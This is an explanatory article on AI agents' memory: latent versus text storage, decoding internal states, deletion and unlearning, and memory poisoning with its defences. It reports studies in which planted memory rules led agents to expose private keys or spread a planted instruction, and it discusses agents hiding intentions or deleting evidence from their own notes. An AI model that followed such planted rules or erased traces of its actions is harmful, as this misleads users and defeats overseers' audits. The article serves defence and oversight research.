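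On a test of checking claims against a knowledge base, the system was right 84.33% of the time, compared with 80.43% when the model had all the documents as text. With 512 documents, it took 0.74 seconds to answer instead of 19.9. In TextWorld, a text game in which an agent explores rooms and has to reach a goal within 50 turns, the system added each turn's events to the store. The agent succeeded in 24.2% of games, compared with 18.6% when it had its full history as text, and it spent less time wandering through rooms it had already explored.

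Text did better when the documents were short or the wording mattered. On medical questions with only 324 tokens of source material, Memorilla scored 59% and the best text-based method scored 69%. On questions about long stories, conventional search did better on those beginning with "who" or "which", while Memorilla did better on "why" and "how". A plotter needs names and numbers as well as the general idea, so it would lose some of that detail by giving up text.

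Some of Memorilla's lead may have come from training, because its module had trained on examples from the same question-answering tests and the model that read the full text had not. Another latent system, *ElasticMem* (2026), raised accuracy on a set of questions from 0.588 for the best existing method to 0.742. But when the researchers gave the model extra training in using a text memory, it scored 0.682, so more than half of the gain may have been due to training. They don't claim that the text and latent versions were exactly comparable.

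These modules are research, but some released models already have a kind of latent memory that works within a session. Hybrid models such as Qwen3.5 combine attention, which gives access to the exact words, with recurrent layers, which condense everything read so far into a fixed-size block of numbers. In *Balancing Memory Pathways*, Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026) blocked each in turn while a small version of Qwen3.5 answered questions about long texts. Its accuracy fell from 30.2% to 20.2% without the recurrent layers and to 5.1% without attention, so it relied mostly on attention. Special training made the model use the recurrent layers more and raised its accuracy by 3.9 points on average, which gives developers some reason to make more use of them.

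### Training during use and continual learning

A model can also store memory in its weights. In test-time training, it adjusts its weights as it reads, so it doesn't have to look back at the whole text. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) reports that such a model was 2.7 times as fast as one with ordinary attention on a context of 128,000 tokens, because its speed doesn't depend on the context's length. The method is still experimental. *Latent Context Compilation* (2026) notes that storing particular texts in the weights often makes a model worse at following instructions in general, and that the result can't be moved to another model.

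Continual learning aims more broadly to let a model keep improving from its work, and at least one product uses it. Cursor, which makes a widely used AI code editor, turns its users' interactions into a training signal for its Composer model and says it can produce a new version every five hours. Yet *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, a newsletter essay written after the Hugging Face attack, describes continual learning as still "entirely explicit", meaning text files that programs insert into the context. The essay treats a model that updates its weights every night and remembers a task from 200 days ago as a vision of the future.

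Both descriptions can be right, because Cursor's training teaches the model what users in general prefer without giving it a record of what it did for a particular customer. Redwood Research similarly argues that if people's feedback determines what such training reinforces, an instance has no obvious way to use it to pass on a particular thought. The instance would already have to be manipulating its training, and even then the message might not get through. Training a model directly on its own conversations and documents would be a much better way to pass on messages.

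Researchers are still working on agents that learn on the job. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) work on the problem that an agent in the real world usually gets only one attempt at each situation, because an interaction with a customer, for example, can't be reset and tried again. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them itself. In eight sessions it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and nobody had replicated the result by late November.

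The researchers want a person to approve every model that has edited itself, but that person would have only test scores and no text to read. If the shop's agent could store its intention about the card details by editing itself, an inspector would have to observe the agent acting on that intention to discover it.

### What favours text and what favours numbers

Redwood Research recommends keeping long-term memory in text but fears that this "may be uncompetitive". Speed is one reason, as the *Memorilla* timings show, and the loss of visual information is another. *The Latent Space*, a 2026 survey, argues that an agent that works with screens or moves around a room loses the layout and much of the visual detail when it turns what it sees into words.

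Storing ordinary writing as numbers often takes more space than storing the text itself. *One Token per Multimodal Evidence* (2026) stores each item as 4,096 numbers, which take up about 8 kilobytes, the same space as about 1,400 words of English. This saves space for an uncompressed image larger than about 53 by 53 pixels, but not for a paragraph.

Better models may also make text more attractive. *MemoryTax* (2026) compared specially designed memory systems with coding agents that searched the raw record. A coding agent called Pi, running Claude Opus 5.5, had the best balance of cost and accuracy. But the test used a single conversation, and most of Pi's lead came from photo captions that the other methods never received. Where both sides had the same text, they differed by one answer. The result is weak evidence that text is better, but it suggests that a strong model loses little by using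 it.

Portability is probably the strongest argument for text. AI companies replace their models several times a year, and the next model can't use a cache or a set of weight changes made for the previous one. A business that had stored five years of its agents' experience that way would have to start again at each upgrade or stay with an old model. Text also lets users move to a rival product, correct what a chatbot has stored about them, and show an auditor what happened.

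Over the next few years, systems will probably keep text as the lasting record and store numbers beside it for speed, much as Kfir and Kfir propose. *NextMem* (2026) describes a variation in which a program can turn compressed latent memory back into the original text. People could read the record in either case, provided that companies keep the text and that the numbers contain nothing that isn't in the text. For now, operators miss more because of encryption and lack of attention than because of latent memory.

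### Reading thoughts and internal states

If memory were no longer stored as text, operators would have to interpret a model's internal states, much like reading a person's thoughts. Jerry Tang and colleagues (2023) came closest to reading thoughts without surgery. After three volunteers had each spent 16 hours in a brain scanner listening to stories, a program could roughly paraphrase a new story they heard or imagined. It barely worked on anyone it hadn't been trained on, and the volunteers could defeat it by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story. By 2025 Tang and Alexander Huth had reduced the training needed for a new person to about an hour, but that person still had to cooperate.

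Implanted electrodes do better. Erin Kunz and colleagues (2025) used them to decode sentences that four people with severe paralysis only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy. These people were volunteers trying to be understood, and no interrogator could have used either method on Guy Fawkes.

An operator with access to an AI model can record every number it computes, and rerun the same input as often as necessary, without the model's cooperation. Simple measurements exposed the models in the "Sleeper Agents" work, but interpreting the numbers is harder when nobody knows what to look for.

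One new method is the natural language autoencoder, which uses two adapted copies of the model under study (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). One copy describes an internal state in words, and the other tries to rebuild the state from the description. If the rebuilt state is close to the original, the description gets a good score. Nobody has correct descriptions to compare against, but the method doesn't need them.

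But a description can score well without being true. According to *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), the score shows only that the words contain enough information to rebuild the state. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this by replacing one claim in each description with a false one. A program then had to match each description to one of 40 internal states. It chose correctly 95.0% of the time with the original descriptions and 94.9% with the falsified ones, compared with 2.5% for guessing. The false claim moved the rebuilt state 0.06 degrees further from the true one, while a description of a different state moved it 23.86 degrees further.

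So a good score is a reason to believe the description has the right subject, but not that each statement in it is correct. If the shop agent's internal state was about card details, a description might well mention them, but the score might hardly change if the description had "delete them" instead of "copy them".

Longer training doesn't simply solve this. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that longer training made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details. They propose a different training signal that slows the growth of such details. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried the method on tasks closer to an inspector's work, such as checking whether a hint had misled a model or the model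 had made something up without saying so. Scores on all of their tests rose early in training, but some fell again later. They improved the results and reduced false claims by drawing on several layers of the network and several points in the text.

An operator could treat such a description like an anonymous tip, worth following up but not enough to convict. The letter to Lord Monteagle gave no names and didn't mention gunpowder, so the king's men still had to search the storeroom.

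## Can stored memory be corrected?

An agent's notes can be corrected in ways that a person's memory can't. An operator who finds a suspicious line can delete it or restore last week's version of the whole file. The operator can also rerun the agent from the same point without that line and compare the results, which is especially valuable because it shows what the line caused.

### Running the same moment again

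Suppose the online shop's agent has started to split large orders into several card payments, and customers are complaining. The operator suspects a line in the notes, which states that the new payment provider refuses payments over €500. As with the instruction about card details, the operator can run a copy of the agent a hundred times with the line and a hundred times without it. To test the line alone, every run has to start just before the same order, with the same model, request and files. The effect of the line is

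effect = share of runs that split the order with the line − share that split it without the line

If the agent splits the order in 90 of 100 runs with the line and in 4 of 100 without it, the effect is 86 percentage points. Everything else is the same, so only the line or chance can explain the difference. If an employee had split the order, his manager could ask him why, but he might be wrong about his own reasons. She couldn't rerun that morning without the belief to check.

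A model picks its words partly at random, so the difference between 12 splits in 100 and 7 in 100 could easily be luck. The difference is 5 percentage points, and its standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88/100 + 0.07 × 0.93/100), or about 4 points.

Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, used this method on false memories they had planted in agents. They reran cases where an agent had given the answer the false memory was meant to produce, this time with that memory removed. The answers returned to normal in 95.7% of cases when the false memory was a single entry, 88.9% when several entries had worked together, and 92.2% when an entry took effect only in certain situations.

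Testing one entry at a time can mislead. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the changes in the answer when the operator removes each of two entries alone, and Δ₁₂ the change when both go. Gao and colleagues measure the interaction as

Ω = Δ₁ + Δ₂ − Δ₁₂

If the false answer needs both entries, removing either one fixes it, so Ω is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. But if the two entries are copies of the same claim, removing only one changes nothing, and Ω is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. An operator who tested the copies separately would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

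A fair rerun also needs the same version of the model and a record of everything the agent received, including replies from outside services. Removing a line shortens the context slightly, so a careful operator would replace it with a harmless line of similar length.

Restoring an old version, known as rollback, is simpler but cruder, because it discards every useful note since that date and can't reverse payments the agent has already taken. *Always-On Agents* calls rollback the rarest capability in managing agents' memory. It also lists rollback as a new target for attackers, presumably because anyone who can trigger it could bring back a bad entry. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system called Kumiho that keeps every revision permanently and labels the current ones. The agent normally retrieves only current entries, but an auditor can go through the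 full history.

### What remains of a false entry

The line about the €500 limit began with a typing error. On Monday a programmer told the agent in a chat that the provider refuses payments over €500, when the real limit was €5,000. By Friday the error had reached three other places:

| Place | What it contains | After the programmer deletes his message |
|---|---|---|
| Chat log | His message about the limit | Gone from the log, though backups may keep it |
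| Summary of the week's chats | "Provider's limit: €500" | Still there |
| Notes file | "Split any order over €500 into smaller payments" | Still there, with no mention of the programmer |
| Payment code | A rule that splits any order over €500 | Still there, and it works without the agent consulting any memory |

The operator could also delete the lines in the summary and the notes. But the next time the agent worked on the payment code, it might find the rule, conclude that the provider had a €500 limit and write a new note about it.

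Gadgil and colleagues observed code serving as a record in this way. They planted a rule in a memory file that told a coding agent to add code exposing a private key. Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed in six of ten first sessions, and the code went into a project file. It obeyed in all ten later sessions on a similar task, which the researchers attribute to the example already in the project. Deleting the rule between sessions would have left that example in place.

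*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three kinds of residue that deletion leaves behind. Content residue is text that someone can still read, such as the line in the summary. Behavioural residue is a continuing influence on decisions, as when the agent keeps splitting orders. Derivational residue lets someone infer the deleted information from things made with it, as a reader of the payment code could infer the supposed limit.

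Agents produce many copies of the information they store. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) reports that a language model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation, and such systems also write new memories from old ones. Deleted text can survive in unused parts of a database, in search indexes and in backups. One version of mem0, a memory system for agents, copied the old text of a deleted memory into its history table.

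In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) tested whether deleted information still affects an agent's answers. They gave an agent an invented secret code, let the system build a summary, and then deleted the original message. A matched agent went through the same steps but never received the code. When asked for the code, the first agent gave it exactly in about two thirds of cases and the second never did, so the knowledge must have come from the deleted message. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was small and fairly old, and the summary repeated the original messages word for word, which made recovery easy.

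In another test, the memory held a code only as parts in separate entries, along with a public rule for joining them. Three small models still rebuilt the exact code in 62% to 99% of cases. When the system removed or rebuilt every summary that had drawn on the deleted message, recovery fell to zero in the settings tested. This required a complete record of where each summary came from, which real systems often lack.

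Even a complete record of a fact's copies can miss related remarks. If a woman deletes the message telling a chatbot she is pregnant, her question about maternity leave may remain. *MemCut* (2026) tested deletion with 456 facts. After it removed the message that disclosed a fact and everything derived from that message, 85% to 99% of the facts were still recoverable from the rest of the store. The assistants answered fewer questions about the facts, so a user might have thought the deletion had worked. A wider clean-up, in which a language model chose what to delete from twenty related items, still left 39% to 76% of the facts recoverable.

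Asking the agent to forget is even less reliable. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) found that a memory system that cannot remove entries may report that the information is unavailable while keeping it in storage, where an attacker can still access it. Of the systems tested, only LangMem could remove notes during a conversation, and it could remove only the notes its search found.

Removing too much of an agent's record, or removing it clumsily, also causes problems. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) deleted parts of coding agents' working history. When it cut half of the tool output and left fragments, 67 of one agent's runs got stuck in loops, compared with eight when it removed whole turns and left a notice in their place. The agents sometimes mistook the fragments for damage to the program they were working on and tried to repair it. A notice avoids this, but the agent can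 then see that someone has edited its record.

### Removing something from the weights

A fact in a model's weights has no separate entry to delete. Training on a sentence slightly changes many weights, and the same weights help the model with many other subjects. The sure way to remove the fact is to retrain the model from the beginning without it, which is far too expensive to do for each correction. Researchers have therefore developed "unlearning", further training that aims to make a model lose particular knowledge and keep the rest. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial agents, distinguishes stored memory, which an operator can delete or let expire, from memory in weights, which requires unlearning or direct editing of the weights.

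Unlearning often suppresses knowledge without erasing it. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models that had been through unlearning and still worked well on other subjects. On average, the models retained 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. This rose to 83% when the researchers compressed the models by rounding each weight to one of sixteen values, a common way to save memory. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that many rounded to the same values as the original weights. For example, if the compressed model stored only steps of 0.1, a weight that unlearning had moved from 0.41 to 0.38 would round to 0.4, just as the original would.

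In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger found that retraining could also bring knowledge back. They retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning had targeted, and the models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on other targeted facts that were not in the retraining. So if an operator used unlearning on a harmful rule, like those in the "Sleeper Agents" models, and the model stopped following it, the operator would still have reason to doubt that the rule was gone.

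An agent may have the same fact in both its weights and its notes. The operator then has to remove it from both, or the agent can use its weights to write the fact back into its notes. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* includes one method that coordinates the two removals, but most work on unlearning deals only with weights.

### Outsiders can edit memory too

An outsider can add false entries to an agent's memory, which is called memory poisoning. The agent reads a web page, a document or a message from someone else and saves part of it as if the user had written it. In later sessions, the agent treats that text as trusted.

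Gao and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, on 1,227 cases with three memory designs. With no defence, the false memory led to the attacker's answer in 62.55% of cases. Combining checks before saving and during retrieval cut this to 10.7%, while accuracy on ordinary tasks fell only slightly, from 94.4% to 93.8%.

The defences worked best against single, plainly false entries, cutting their success rate from 45.4% to 3.9%. Entries that did nothing until a particular situation arose were harder to stop, succeeding in 76.7% of cases without a defence and 14.2% with the defences combined. These entries look harmless to a filter that checks each one as it arrives, and an inspector looking for a plotter's notes would have the same weakness.

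Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, put a gate between the agent and any memory that came from outside. The agent can't read such memory directly. When it wants to use an item, the program displays the exact text, its source and the user's original instruction, and a person or another model approves or refuses. The researchers proved that, if the program works as specified, text from outside can influence the agent only through what the gate displays. They tested four models with a published set of attacks that stay dormant until a later session:

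| Model | No defence, across four types of memory | Gate that approves everything | Gate with a model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5 | 10–25% | 10% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0–80% | 10% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0–20% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column are for attacks that were fixed in advance. Jiang and colleagues haven't tested attackers who keep adjusting their text until a checker accepts it. Checking can also make an agent less useful. Kimi K2.5 scored 90 out of 100 for usefulness when every decision at the gate was correct, 89 when it did the checking itself, and 50 when one of the small checking models did it.

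The gate guarantees where a memory came from but not whether it is true. The programmer typed the €500 limit himself, so PerMIT would have treated it as trusted. If he had copied it from a web page, the checker could have rejected it only by comparing it with the real limit.

Deleting an outside source does little once the agent has saved its contents to memory. In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted rules in documents that OpenClaw and Claude Code read while running on GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then removed the documents and started new sessions. When a rule had entered memory, the agents followed it in 59% to 76% of the later tasks. In about 56% of cases, the agent followed the rule, completed the user's task and did nothing that looked abnormal, so checking only whether the task was finished would have missed the problem. The researchers had asked the agents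 to adopt a working convention in the first session, which probably made them more likely to save the rules than in ordinary use.

### When the agent edits its own notes

An agent with permission to update its notes can remove a bad entry before any human notices it. Gadgil and colleagues planted rules and saw several models react to them differently. GPT-5.2 deleted the rule about the private key in all ten repeated trials and wrote its own rule against exposing secrets. Claude Opus 4.7 refused to follow the key rule and flagged it as unsafe, but left it in the file every time. Leaving the rule in place was more respectful of the user's files, but a weaker model working there later might have obeyed it.

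In one case, GPT-5.2 also made the problem worse by moving a planted instruction into AGENTS.md, so every later session would load it. The instruction was to install an outdated software package, and GPT-5.2 failed to recognise that it was harmful.

Even the helpful edits are a problem for an operator who uses the notes as evidence. After GPT-5.2 deleted the rule, the file no longer showed that anyone had planted it. An agent with something to hide could use the same permission to delete evidence, so the operator needs a second record that the agent can't change, such as old versions of the file on another machine or a log that only accepts additions. Without one, the operator may be checking the agent's notes against a record of its actions that the agent also wrote.

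### How suggestion alters human memory

People can also change one another's memories, though with much less control. In 1995 Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 people short accounts of four childhood events, all supposedly from relatives. Three of the events had happened, but the fourth, about getting lost in a shopping mall around age five, was invented. Seven people at first reported remembering all or part of the invented event, and six, or 25%, still did in later interviews. Gillian Murphy and colleagues repeated the study with 123 people in 2023 and found a false memory in 35%. Bernice Andrews and Chris Brewin have since argued that some of these people had accepted only a few of the suggested details.

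So the method failed with most people, and nobody could predict who it would work on. Those who did form a memory added details the researchers had not supplied. By contrast, an operator who changes €500 to €5,000 in a notes file knows exactly which characters changed, though the effect of the change still needs testing.

Undoing a false memory is also uncertain. In 2021 Aileen Oeberst and colleagues got many people to give up implanted memories by explaining that family stories can be wrong and that repeated questioning can create false memories, but some people kept theirs. The researchers had no earlier copy of anyone's memory to restore, and they could not check whether a person had returned to their previous state.

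### Rules for writing, keeping and deleting

Several groups have proposed overlapping rules for agents' memory. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend "minimal, reviewable, and revocable persistence" as the default. The system should record each entry's source, what kind of information it is, and which users and tasks it is for. Entries should expire after a set time. An old or poorly sourced entry shouldn't influence an important action until someone has verified it. If the shop had followed this last rule, somebody would have checked the €500 limit with the provider before the agent changed the payment code.

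*Always-On Agents* proposes similar conditions that should hold from the moment an agent saves something. Information shouldn't gain authority by being stored, or spread to users and tasks it wasn't meant for. Its origin should stay attached when the agent summarises it, and it should be possible to trace what a rollback has to undo. Deletion should remove every copy. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) likewise counts a deletion as correct only if everything the model derived from the message is deleted too. Its system, DeLLM, maps which messages led to which others so it can find them all, but this makes the model's answers somewhat worse.

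Jiang and colleagues propose a form of voting for memory that many agents share. Once enough separate users or agents have approved an entry, it becomes available without further checks, and disputed entries go to a panel. In trials with up to 90 agents, none of 12 planted instructions got through. Voting could slow the spread of a misaligned aim through shared notes, but their simulations show that it works less well when reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, and all the agents in each trial ran on the same family of models.

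The proposals conflict over how much history to keep. A user who deletes a private fact wants every trace of it gone, but an investigator looking into a plot wants every old version of the notes. Saleh and colleagues tested a partial compromise in which the system keeps a coded fingerprint of the deleted information and blocks any new note that matches it. Nobody can read the original from the fingerprint, but the system doesn't block a note that gives the same information in different words.

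Researchers have studied these problems less than how to make agents remember. *Always-On Agents*, a survey from June 2026, classified 435 works and found that they focus more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing it, recovering from errors or giving it up. The survey doesn't claim to cover the whole field. *AfterDeleteBench*, *MemCut* and *Forget the Lineage* all appeared in the five months after it, so work on removal may be starting to catch up.
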